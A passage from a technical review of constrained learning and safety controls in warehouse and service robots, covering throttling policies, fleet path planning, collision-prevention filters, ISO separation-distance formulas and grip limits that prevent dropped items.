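The third study covers the stage after packing, which Amazon calls SLAM (scan, label, apply and manifest). Machines put an address label on each package and release it onto a conveyor. If they release packages too quickly, the conveyors downstream become congested, and protective controls slow or stop them, but if they release packages too slowly, work piles up at the packing stations. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose how long each machine should pause between packages, which is known as throttling.

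The policy makes a decision every 15 minutes to maximise one reward:

$$r = w_1 R_{\text{upstream}} + w_2 R_{\text{downstream}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The reward's upstream term measures the share of recently packed packages that still have no label, and its downstream term measures conveyor congestion. Both are percentages, so neither dominates just because of its units. Training was stable with an upstream weight of 0.1 or 0.3 and less stable at 0.5 or above. The researchers prefer to weight congestion more heavily because it can spread back through the whole system. A single reward is reasonable here because both terms describe the flow of packages, and the conveyors' protective controls work independently of the policy.

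Li and colleagues used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from records of past operation without controlling anything. They trained each of three algorithms five times on the earlier part of a warehouse's records and tested the results on the later part. All changes are relative to how the warehouse was actually run.

| Algorithm | Estimated long-term reward | Estimated immediate reward | Average throttling time |
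|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | +22.97% | −114.20% | −3.18% |
| BCQ | +10.49% | +0.64% | −7.65% |
| TD3+BC | +9.90% | −2.93% | −0.57% |

The researchers chose CQL for its long-term reward. CQL's average reduction in throttling time depends heavily on one of the five repetitions, which achieved 9.14 per cent, compared with between 1.5 and 1.8 per cent for the other four. BCQ reduced throttling time by more than twice as much as CQL on average and gave similar results in every repetition.

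The long-term figure is a prediction. It comes from a method called fitted Q evaluation, which trains a neural network $Q$ to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q\big(s',\,\pi(s')\big)$$

The records contain the situation $s$, the action $a$ that the old system took, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. But $\pi(s')$ is the action the new policy would take next, which the old system may rarely or never have taken. The network then has to estimate the result from different actions in similar situations, and the estimate may be wrong. CQL reduces this risk during training by lowering the predicted value of unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't add data about what those actions would do.

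The estimated gain depends heavily on predicted later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.6, which Li and colleagues use as an example, the first 15 minutes carry 40 per cent of the total weight. If the immediate reward fell by 114 per cent, rewards in later intervals would have to improve by more than 100 per cent to leave a net gain of 23 per cent, assuming a steady baseline. A brief slowdown could conceivably prevent a long jam, but one of the two estimates may also be wrong.

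A second test ran the policies for two simulated hours in a learned model of the warehouse. CQL came first again, which supports choosing it. However, the model's predictions were off by 22.25 per cent on average, and TD3+BC ranked below the existing system, although it had ranked above it in fitted Q evaluation. When the researchers split the results by volume, CQL's estimated gain was 6.21 per cent in quiet periods, 5.90 per cent in normal ones and only 1.89 per cent in busy ones, when congestion matters most. All three figures are far below 22.97 per cent, so the split probably uses a different policy or calculation.

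The throttling figure is more direct, because software can calculate what the policy would recommend in every recorded situation. But once the policy was in control, its decisions would change the queues, and packers might change their pace in response. Li and colleagues have not run a live trial, which could measure these effects by randomly choosing the old or new system each day and comparing congestion, backlog and throttling.

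### Who sets the weights, and when

In all three studies, the learning algorithm maximises a weighted sum. The main difference is how the weights are chosen.

| | Totes | Pickers | Labelling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide | Four limits | Which finished policy to use | Two weights |
| When the trade-off is settled | During training | After training | Before training |
| How human workload enters | Length of the manual queue | Spread of kilograms lifted | It doesn't |
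| Evidence | Simulator calibrated with operational data | Simulator based on company data | Past records and a learned model |

Limits suit the tote problem because a site knows roughly how many totes its stations can hold. Few managers could say in advance how large a spread between pickers, in kilograms, is acceptable, so it helps to show them what they would give up for each level of fairness. Once they have chosen a policy, though, they can use its spread as a limit the next time the software needs training, because the old weights may give a different spread after the building changes.

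None of the three objectives limits how much one person lifts in an hour. The picker study could add such a limit fairly easily, since its simulator already records each picker's total and the time. The software would then have to slow the work down when everyone was close to the limit, even if the work was shared evenly.

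## Preventing collisions through planning and safety controls

A limit on the average number of contacts can't rule out hitting a person, so designers usually assign collision avoidance to software or hardware separate from the learned policy. This separate system checks the policy's commands for where to go and how fast, and can replace them.

These checks are also easier to verify than a neural network, which nobody can test in every situation. A route plan for 100 robots lists their positions over time, and a short program can confirm that no two robots occupy the same position at once. The check remains valid after the team retrains the policy because it doesn't depend on how the policy works.

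Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Can Learn To Safely Navigate Warehouses* describes robots that learn by trial and error to plan their own paths around obstacles, using only what their sensors detect within 10 to 30 metres. A site can add such robots without a more powerful central computer. But avoiding collisions then depends on how well each robot has learned to do so, and purely learned methods have not consistently outperformed planners that search for routes for warehouse fleets.

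### Planning routes for a fleet

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) means planning routes for many robots at once so that no two collide. The standard version divides the floor into cells and time into steps. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, list the conflicts that a plan must avoid:

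- *Obstacle conflict*: a robot enters a cell that contains a rack or a wall.
- *Vertex conflict*: two robots occupy the same cell at the same step.
- *Edge conflict*: two robots swap cells in one step, so they would meet head-on.

In the "lifelong" version, each robot gets a new destination as soon as it reaches its current one, and the objective is throughput. The objective needs no penalty weight for collisions because the planner rejects any plan that contains one.

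Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so many planners use a shortcut from 1987 called *prioritised planning*. The planner ranks the robots and finds their routes in that order, making each route avoid the ones already planned.

Suppose a corridor is five cells long and one cell wide, with a passing bay beside cell 4. Robot A must go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. If A has priority, the planner produces this:

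| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 5 |
| 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 4 |
| 2 | Cell 3 | Bay |
| 3 | Cell 4 | Bay |
| 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 4 |
| 5 | Cell 5 | Cell 3 |
| 6 | Cell 5 | Cell 2 |
| 7 | Cell 5 | Cell 1 |

B arrives three steps later than it would have alone. If B has priority instead, it drives straight to cell 1, and A can't reach the bay without passing through B. The planner finds no route for A, even though the other order works. Two robots have only two possible priority orders, but the number of orders for 100 robots has 158 digits.

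New tasks arrive constantly, so planning far ahead is wasteful. With a *rolling window*, the planner plans routes for the next $w$ steps, the robots carry out the first $h$ of them, and the planner then replans. Zheng and colleagues trained their system with $w = 20$ and $h = 5$, so an 800-step simulation involved 160 rounds of planning. A plan is free of conflicts only within its window, and a choice that works for 20 steps can still cause a jam later.

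If an order leaves a robot without a route, a repair step sends it along its shortest path and inserts a wait wherever the next move would cause a conflict. With B first in the corridor, the two robots would drive towards each other, stop before colliding and remain stuck there, so neither would reach its destination.

### Learning which robot goes first

Zheng and colleagues, from MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic, trained a neural network to choose the order. Each round of planning has four steps:

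1. The network receives every robot's shortest path to its coming destinations.
2. It proposes five priority orders, building each one robot at a time.
3. The planner tries all five and scores them by the length of the routes, with a heavy penalty for each robot left without one. It keeps the order with the best score.
4. The repair step removes any remaining conflicts, and the robots drive for five steps.

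The network trains on this reward, where $N$ is the number of robots:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(d_{i,t} + 1000\,c_{i,t} + 1000\,s_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $d_{i,t}$ is robot $i$'s average distance to its remaining destinations. The term $c_{i,t}$ is 1 if the robot will wait for all of the next five steps, and $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if the planner found no route for it. This is a weighted sum with fixed penalties, a form that makes contact rates hard to control. It is acceptable here because the planner and the repair step prevent collisions whatever the weights are, so a bad weight only reduces throughput. When the researchers retrained with weights of 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, throughput generally improved up to about 1,000 and then levelled off. They note that the weights should grow with map size.

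They tested the system in simulation on two maps. One is based on an Amazon fulfilment centre, halved in size to make it more crowded, with obstacles covering 15.3 per cent of the area. The other has narrow cross-aisles and follows the shape of a Symbotic warehouse but not its exact dimensions, with obstacles covering 56.6 per cent of the area. Every method had one second of computing time per round. The table shows the tasks completed per robot in 800 steps, averaged over 16 runs.

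| Method | Amazon map: 80 robots | 100 | 120 | Symbotic map: 80 robots | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned priorities | 31.80 | 28.84 | 25.56 | 18.38 | 15.38 | 11.31 |
| Random priorities, best of five | 30.85 | 25.92 | 21.74 | 16.51 | 11.39 | 8.21 |
| WPPL: quick plan, then local improvements | 29.70 | 26.60 | 23.59 | 16.29 | 13.73 | 10.05 |
| RH-PBS: search over priorities | 22.13 | 4.92 | 3.37 | 20.83 | 14.04 | 1.76 |
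| PIBT: local decisions, one step at a time | 21.19 | 18.62 | 16.09 | 5.16 | 3.65 | 2.67 |
| RH-CBS: search for the best plan | 4.94 | 3.58 | 2.84 | 3.27 | 2.15 | 1.50 |

The reported 25 per cent is the average gain over the same planner with random priorities. Individual gains range from 3 per cent, with 80 robots on the Amazon map, to 80 per cent, with 120 robots on the Symbotic map and only one priority order tried per round. The learned system beat WPPL, which won a robot-routing competition in 2023, by 7 to 13 per cent. RH-PBS beat the learned system with 80 robots on the Symbotic map, but its performance collapsed as more robots were added. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes the 25 per cent more broadly, as a gain over traditional algorithms as well as random search.

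A site that can choose its fleet size would gain less. On the Symbotic map, going from 100 robots to 120 cut the learned system's total output by about 12 per cent, because the extra robots mostly got in the way. When Zheng and colleagues compared each method at its own best fleet size and window, the learned system beat the next-best method by about 6 per cent on the Amazon map and 4 per cent on the Symbotic one. The next-best method on the Symbotic map, RH-PBS, needed only 80 robots, compared with 100 for the learned system, so a company might prefer it to save money on robots. Even so, Han Zheng told MIT News that a gain of 2 or 3 per cent can matter a great deal in a giant warehouse.

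The network learned to give priority to robots stuck deep in a jam. Robots at the edge then back away from their destinations to let the others out, as B would have to in the corridor. In one run, the researchers let a jam form under random priorities and switched to the learned ones at round 30. The jam began to clear about 15 rounds later.

The network relies on a repair step to prevent collisions. With 120 robots on the Symbotic map, 97 per cent of the orders the network chose left at least one robot without a route, so the repair step was needed in almost every round. The network works only on maps the same size as the one it was trained on, though it coped with longer aisles and relocated docks. Symbotic funded the work, and MIT News describes the system as still far from real-world deployment.

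### When a robot is late or stalls

The simulated robots always move on time. Zheng and colleagues leave random delays to future work, but on a real floor, slipping wheels and varying loads can delay robots. In the corridor plan, B leaves the bay at step 4, just as A moves on to cell 5. If A is one step late, both robots will be in cell 4.

The planner can keep each cell empty for one step after a robot leaves it. B would then arrive at step 8 instead of step 7, so a one-step delay by A would not cause a collision, but a two-step delay still would. Alternatively, the fleet software can enforce the order in which robots use a cell instead of the exact times. B may enter cell 4 only after A has reported leaving it, so A can be any number of steps late without a collision.

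Under the second method, when a robot stalls, every robot due to follow it waits, and so do the robots behind those. After a while the software has to treat the stalled robot as an obstacle and plan around it. If it has stopped in an aisle one robot wide, other robots cannot reach anything beyond it until someone clears the aisle. According to MIT News, a company may have to shut an entire warehouse for hours to sort out congestion or a collision by hand.

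Fleet planning also covers only what is on the map. It doesn't account for a fallen carton or a technician coming to fetch the stalled robot, so each robot needs its own collision protection.

### Filters on a single robot

Engineers can build a safety filter in several ways, which differ in what they need to know about the robot.

A *shield* starts from a rule in formal logic, such as "never enter the lift lobby while the fire alarm is sounding". Software translates the rule into an automaton, a small diagram that tracks whether the robot is following the rule. The software then combines the automaton with a model of how the robot moves to find the situations that would make a violation unavoidable. While the robot is operating, the shield blocks every action that could lead to one of those situations. An alarm can start at any moment, so if the robot needs two grid cells to stop, the shield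 would have to slow it two cells before the lobby even when no alarm is sounding.

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) point out in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* that shields typically need known dynamics or a model that divides the environment into discrete situations. If the robot needs three cells to stop on a wet floor, a shield that assumes two will let it into the lobby. Their method doesn't need such a model. It takes the safety conditions from the automaton and trains a network to predict whether an action will ever break them. The method worked on a physical arm in a cluttered, cabinet-like space, but a learned prediction can be wrong, so it can't enforce a prohibition by itself.

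*Control barrier functions* suit continuous movement better. The designer defines a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then allows only actions $u$ that satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

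Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 metres from a rack. If it is driving straight at the rack at speed $v$ from distance $d$, then $h = d - 0.5$ and $\dot h = -v$, so the inequality becomes $v \le \alpha(d - 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may drive at 1.5 m/s when it is 2 metres away and at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away. If the policy outputs 1.2 m/s at 1 metre, the filter sends 0.5 m/s to the motors, but it would leave an output of 0.3 m/s unchanged.

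Collisions with people are harder to prevent because people move too and a robot can't brake instantly. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore bases $h$ on how close the robot and person would come during an emergency stop, assuming that the robot keeps its speed for a reaction time and then brakes evenly. The guarantee depends on such assumptions, and even a correct filter can't stop someone from walking into a stationary robot.

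The last layer is a *certified stop*, which overrides the policy, the planner and any other filter. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot's normal speed is multiplied by

$$s(d) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

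where $d$ is the distance to the nearest person, $d_0$ is the edge of the protective field and $d_1$ is the edge of the warning field. The robot slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field and stops when they reach the protective one. "Certified" means that an assessor has confirmed that the whole chain, from scanner to brakes, fails rarely enough for the risk. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the previous robot standard often demanded the same reliability level for every safety function, whereas the 2025 edition sets the level for each function according to its risk.

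This approach relies on the machine being safe once it stops. A wheeled platform stays upright when the brakes engage, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the stopping time depends on the balancing policy and where the robot is in its stride. The researchers could only use the worst stopping time they had measured, and they do not claim the complete system is certified.

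### How far away the robot must stop

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the standard formula. With even braking, they give

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot at speed $v_r$. $T_r$ is the reaction time, $a$ is the braking deceleration and $T_s = v_r/a$ is the time the robot takes to brake. $C$ allows for how far a body part can reach into the field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

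Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s². The distances below are in metres, rounded, and exclude the allowances.

| | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.76 | 1.01 |
| The robot travels before the brakes act | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The robot travels while braking | 0.75 | 0.21 |
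| Total | 2.66 | 1.31 |

At the higher speed, the person covers about two thirds of the distance, so better brakes help mainly because the person walks less far before the robot stops. The formula also gives a speed limit for blind corners. If the scanner can see only 2 metres past the end of a rack, the robot must approach at about 1.2 m/s or less, before allowances.

All of these inputs change over time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, whose braking falls to 1.2 m/s² and whose sensing error grows by 10 centimetres. The robot then needs 2.86 metres, which is 0.956 metres more than before, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. The same changes would raise the 2.66 metres in the table to about 3.53. A protective field that is correct on the first day can therefore become too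 small as the robot wears, unless someone remeasures its stopping distance.

The formula comes from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the formula is now in Annex L, a binding part of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025). That standard covers industrial robots, such as picking arms, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and assumes the people nearby are working adults. Its companion, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. The calculation is still a useful estimate for a hospital robot, but it doesn't show that the robot meets the standard that applies to it.

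A more general standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers the placement of scanners and other safeguards on any machine. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its basic formula as $S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$, where $K$ is 1.6 m/s for a walking person and $T$ is the total time to stop. For a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, $K \times T$ is the same 1.76 metres as in the table. The remaining 0.90 metres is the robot's own travel, which matters because the hazard is moving. The 2024 edition added a calculation for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown. If the standard for a particular type of machine differs, as the one for driverless trucks may, it takes precedence.

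The general standard applies to people aged 14 and over and does not cover running, jumping or falling. Those exclusions matter in a hospital corridor. If a child runs at 3 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, the required distance grows from 2.66 metres to 4.20 metres.

### Deadlocks and robots that freeze

Every control described so far can stop a robot, but none guarantees that it will start again. The repair step in fleet planning can leave robots in a ring, each waiting for the cell in front to clear. Zheng and colleagues rarely saw this in their tests, but they do not guarantee that the ring will clear. Two delivery robots that meet at a doorway can also get stuck if each treats the other as an obstacle. A fixed right-of-way rule resolves the doorway standoff, and changing the robots' priority order often clears the ring.

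A robot can also get stuck while moving. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which one controller drove a robot towards a goal through an unsafe area, and a safety controller drove it back out. The first controller then drove it back in, and the cycle repeated, so the robot never reached the goal. A counter that raises an alarm when a robot revisits the same spot several times would detect this loop.

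Crowds are the main difficulty for service robots. The separation formula assumes that everyone nearby is about to walk straight at the robot. With the same reaction time and brakes as before, it limits the robot to about 0.6 m/s when someone is 1 metre away and about 0.27 m/s when someone is half a metre away. If the allowances add 0.3 metres, the second limit drops to about 0.03 m/s, almost a standstill. During visiting hours a corridor may never be clear enough for the robot to move, and a robot that freezes there can block a bed. Even an excellent policy makes no difference then, because the filter rejects all its actions.

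Slower robots need less room, so a designer can often improve progress through a busy corridor by lowering the top speed. Knowing which way a person is walking helps more. If the robot is following someone who is walking away, the person's term disappears from the calculation, and the distance needed at 1.5 m/s falls from 2.66 metres to 0.90 metres. The 2024 standard has a separate calculation for a known direction of approach. However, the person may turn round, and a pedestrian-prediction network would need certification before the stop system could rely on it.

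Another option is to make contact harmless. A light, padded robot moving no faster than walking pace may be allowed to touch people if the force stays within limits, and the industrial standard has rules for this. That wouldn't suit a robot that carries 500 kilograms of linen, or one that meets patients who fall easily. The hospital can schedule these robots' deliveries outside visiting hours and provide bays where they wait for a crowd to pass. These measures reduce the number of deliveries, but the hospital can't weaken the stop system to make up the difference.

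### Training with the filter and without it

A policy can come to depend on its safety filter. If the filter always brakes in time during training, and braking reduces the reward only slightly, the policy gains nothing by slowing down for people, so it learns to drive at them at full speed. Nobody is hit, but the robot brakes hard all day, frightens people and throws its load forward. The next team to use the policy may also have a weaker filter. To discourage this, designers can train the policy under a limit on how often the filter intervenes, such as once per 100 trips.

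Training without the filter and adding it later causes a different problem, which Rietz and colleagues measured in a simulated warehouse. A small mobile robot with an arm had to collect an item and deliver it while a forklift moved around. A *behaviour tree*, which is an ordered set of checks, switched between learned controllers for moving, grasping and placing, and it triggered an emergency stop if the robot was not safe from the forklift.

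The researchers added *progress constraints*, which stop a controller from undoing a step the robot has completed. For instance, the controller that carries the item to its destination may not let go of it. A network blocks any action that it estimates would lead to such a setback, whether immediately or later. The table shows results from 1,000 random episodes for each version.

| Version | Successful | Timed out | Episodes with a lost item | Episodes that broke the forklift condition |
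|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 3% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No constraints in training, added afterwards | 44% | 31% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalty in the reward | 83% | 1% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalty in the reward, constraints added afterwards | 82% | 1% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Constraints during training | 93% | 0% | 0% | 19.3% |

Adding the constraints after training almost eliminated lost items but cut the success rate from 78 to 44 per cent. In Rietz and colleagues' example, a placing controller has learned to finish by dropping the item from too high, so when the constraint blocks the drop, the controller has no other way to finish and runs out of time. The success rate of the version trained with penalties fell by only one percentage point, presumably because it had already learned to avoid most of what the constraints block. Training with the constraints also reduced the experience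 needed to learn the placing task from 22 million steps to about 13 million, because the robot didn't explore forbidden actions.

The filter here is a learned network, and it was much better at preventing task failure than at keeping the robot away from the forklift. Even the best version broke the forklift condition in 19.3 per cent of episodes. At most 7 per cent of episodes failed, so the robot usually recovered, but a real site would need a certified stop to keep robot and forklift apart. That stop should be in the simulator from the beginning, with realistic braking distances. Otherwise the controllers will first run with it on the warehouse floor, where they may time out as they did when the researchers added constraints late.

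## Constraints for dropped items and battery charge

A robot that brakes hard for a person may throw off its load, and one that waits a long time for a corridor to clear may run out of charge. The controls that prevent collisions don't prevent either failure. Grip and battery charge need their own limits that hold at every moment, because an arm can lose an item in a fraction of a second and a robot with an empty battery can't drive to a charger.

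### How speed causes drops

When an arm lifts an item with a suction cup, the cup has to carry the item's weight and also supply the force that speeds it up. The arm keeps its grip if

$$m\,(g + a) \le \frac{F}{k}$$

where $m$ is the item's mass, $g$ is gravity (9.81 m/s²), $a$ is the upward acceleration, $F$ is the largest force the cup can hold and $k$ is a safety factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cup holds 60 N and the safety factor is 2, which leaves 30 N. The arm may then accelerate a 1.5 kg item upward at about 10.2 m/s², but a 2.5 kg item at only about 2.2 m/s². If it speeds up and brakes at the same rate, lifting the lighter item by 1 metre takes 0.63 seconds and lifting the heavier one takes 1.35.

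An item's weight is often unknown. If the arm accelerates the 2.5 kg item at 10.2 m/s², the limit for a 1.5 kg item, the cup must hold 50 N. That is within its 60 N capacity, so the item stays on, but it uses up most of the safety factor. An item of 3.2 kg would need 64 N and would fall. A safety factor of 2 therefore covers items up to twice as heavy as expected, but only if the cup can hold 60 N, which it may not on a dusty box or a wrinkled bag.

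If the cup grips a box by its side, friction has to carry the weight. *Grasp Failure Constraints for Fast and Reliable Pick-and-Place Using Multi-Suction-Cup Grippers* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a friction coefficient of 0.7 matched the measurements. That coefficient reduces the 30 N limit to 21 N. The arm may then accelerate the 1.5 kg item upward at only 4.2 m/s², and it can't hold the 2.5 kg item within the safety factor.

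Adding more cups helps, but a designer who adds up the cups' forces will overestimate the grip. Lee and colleagues tested a gripper with six cups and a combined suction force of roughly 720 to 930 N. It usually let go once the pull on any single cup exceeded about 155 N, because that cup's load shifted to its neighbours and they failed too.

### Planning fast motions under grip limits

Engineers often choose an acceleration limit by trial and error and apply it to every item. A motion planner can instead search for the fastest motion that a particular load will tolerate. Ichnowski, Avigal and colleagues (2021), in *GOMP-FIT*, did this for fragile items and open containers. Their planner divides a motion into short, equal time steps and looks for joint positions that avoid obstacles and stay within the limits of the arm and the load. It then removes time steps and searches again until it finds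 no solution, and it keeps the shortest motion that worked. The limits on the load are

$$\|a_{ee}\| \le a_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{angle}(a_{ee},\, n) \le \theta_{\max}$$

where $a_{ee}$ is the acceleration that the load experiences, including gravity, and $n$ is the direction in which the container points. The limit on size protects fragile items, and the limit on angle prevents spills. If an upright cup spills at 15 degrees, the arm can accelerate it sideways at only 2.6 m/s². By tilting the cup into the motion, the arm can go faster without spilling.

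The researchers tested the planner on a physical arm that carried cups of beads over a barrier. An earlier planner without these limits lost about 90 per cent of the beads, while GOMP-FIT lost none and took up to 50 per cent longer. Planners without load limits still spilled between 37 and 100 per cent when given as much time as GOMP-FIT used, so slowing down was not enough without controlling the angle. In a separate test with a limit of twice the acceleration of gravity, sensors showed that the real arm sometimes slightly exceeded the limit. Designers should therefore set the planned limit somewhat below the acceleration that breaks the item.

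Suction cups are harder to model because they stretch before they let go. In *GOMP-ST*, Avigal, Ichnowski and colleagues (2022) had a robot lift steel blocks in thousands of different ways while a pressure sensor recorded when the suction failed. They trained a neural network on these records to give a short history of accelerations a score from 0 (held) to 1 (lost). The planner had to keep this score below a threshold. In the table, each method made 15 transfers with each of four blocks weighing 1.3 to 1.7 kg.

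| Limit on suction | Loads kept, out of 60 | Time per transfer, by block (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.36 |
| Calculated, assuming rigid cups | 60 | 2.30 to 4.46 |
| Learned, threshold 0.05 | 60 | 2.43 to 2.80 |
| Learned, threshold 0.5 | 59 | 1.81 to 1.98 |
| Learned, threshold 0.95 | 30 | 1.73 to 1.79 |
| Learned, threshold 0.5, current acceleration only | 0 | 1.17 to 1.64 |

At a threshold of 0.5, transfers were 16 to 58 per cent faster with the learned limit than with the calculated one. Raising the threshold to 0.95 saved only another 0.12 seconds per transfer on average, and the arm lost half its loads. The threshold isn't a probability of failure, so the designer has to find a suitable value by testing. One failure in 60 is weak evidence of reliability, since the true failure rate could be as high as about 9 per cent. The planner was also given the weight of each steel block,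 which is rarely available to a warehouse arm.

Lee and colleagues tested a limit that allows for the suction cups stretching. They calculated it by treating the cups as springs and working out how the load spreads across them. Over 14 box-handling motions, a physical arm dropped three boxes without the limit and none with it. The limit increased the total time by 17 per cent, and more than two thirds of the increase came from the three motions that had ended in a drop.

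Some of the remaining delay was unnecessary. The system estimated the weight of one 5.5 kg box at 8.8 kg and took 1.57 seconds to move it instead of 1.21, although the box had stayed on at the higher speed. If the system had instead estimated an 8.8 kg box at 5.5 kg, the arm would have needed a safety factor of at least 1.6 to keep hold of it. When the researchers used the model to predict which motions would fail, in 8 per cent of cases it wrongly predicted that the grip would hold, compared with 46 per cent for an earlier model. The causes included crumpled boxes and off-centre contents.

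Sudden changes in acceleration, known as jerk, can also make a robot lose its grip. *On the Performance of Jerk-Constrained Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Industrial Manipulators* (2024) reports that an arm unloading boxes was more likely to lose one when its planner did not limit jerk.

Newer planners are fast enough to use a weight measured during the lift. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026) took an average of 26 milliseconds to plan how to handle a small cube in simulation. It also accounts for the load on each of the arm's joints. When the payload rose from 100 to 800 grams, the planned motion relied less on a joint near its torque limit and more on another.

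A controller can also measure the grip and respond to it while the arm is moving. *A control scheme for collaborative object transportation* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that helps a person carry an object with a suction cup. Its controller monitors the force in each chamber of the cup and intervenes when the object is close to detaching. When this function was switched off, the object detached after about five seconds.

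Service robots often carry things on a tray without gripping them. Heins and Schoellig (2024), in *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transportation with Uncertain Inertial Parameters*, planned motions that would keep an object upright for a range of possible weight distributions. Their robot consistently delivered a 56-centimetre-tall object that it dropped when using simpler limits. A mechanical change can make the planning easier. In *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026), a cup and a bottle slid by at most 3 millimetres on a tray that hung from a mobile robot and could swing. They slid further on a fixed tray, even at accelerations calculated to be too low to move them, because the calculation left out vibration and other effects.

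### Drops and damage at Amazon

Amazon's Robin arm picks packages whose weight it can't see. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) trained the model that ranks the arm's possible picks on about 394,000 past attempts. Useful predictors included the package's height, the number of active suction cups and how flat the surface was. The researchers note that hidden factors, such as where the weight lies inside a package, can also affect whether a pick succeeds.

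A later version adjusts each pick before the arm tries it, moving or rotating the cups to raise the predicted chance of success. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the previous method over 2 million physical picks in test cells. Missed picks fell from 2.23 to 1.80 per cent, but the share of attempts in which the arm picked up more than one package rose from 0.84 to 0.89 per cent. The model predicts only missed picks, so the optimisation did not account for multiple picks. The researchers suggest that a better grip also makes it easier to lift two packages together.

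The new method is worth using unless a double pick is more than about nine times as bad as a missed one. By 2023, Robin was handling up to 6 million packages a day (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*). At that scale, the same changes would mean about 26,000 fewer missed picks and 3,000 more double picks a day.

Loose products are harder to pick than packages. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scores picks, trained on colour and depth images from a working Amazon site. About 1 in 12 of the recorded picks failed. In a smaller set of records, where the arm chose its picks at random and items often lay partly under others, nearly 1 in 5 failed. Given a successful pick and a failed one, the model scored the successful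 pick higher 90.6 per cent of the time on the ordinary records and, without retraining, 85.9 per cent of the time on the random ones. A site that uses such scores to limit drops should therefore check them separately on cluttered piles.

The most detailed figures on drops come from *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 100,000 attempts by a robot to put items into the fabric shelves that mobile robots carry. The attempts took place in a working warehouse, and human observers checked every result.

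| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item placed correctly | 85.86% |
| Item not placed, but the robot kept hold of it | 9.31% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Item damaged | 0.24% |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% |

Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage, or just over 61 cases. There were 3,767 falls, so roughly one in 60 damaged anything. Another 10 per cent of the damage came from gripping light boxes too hard and crushing them. Grip force therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, and both depend on the item's weight.

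The robots stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Their planner chooses the item, the shelf compartment and the motion with the highest expected number of items per hour:

$$\Pr(\text{success})\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_1} \;+\; \Pr(\text{failure})\,\frac{N}{T+t_0}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items stowed so far, $T$ is the time taken so far, and $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the times that a success and a failure would take. The formula counts a failure only as lost time. When the robot inserted items directly, failed attempts that ended in a fall or another defect took 10.2 seconds on average, while those in which it kept hold of the item took 18.2 seconds. Judged by speed alone, dropping an item is therefore better than failing safely, so a designer who uses this objective needs a separate penalty or limit for drops. The planner does have some separate rules,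 including one against putting heavy items high up.

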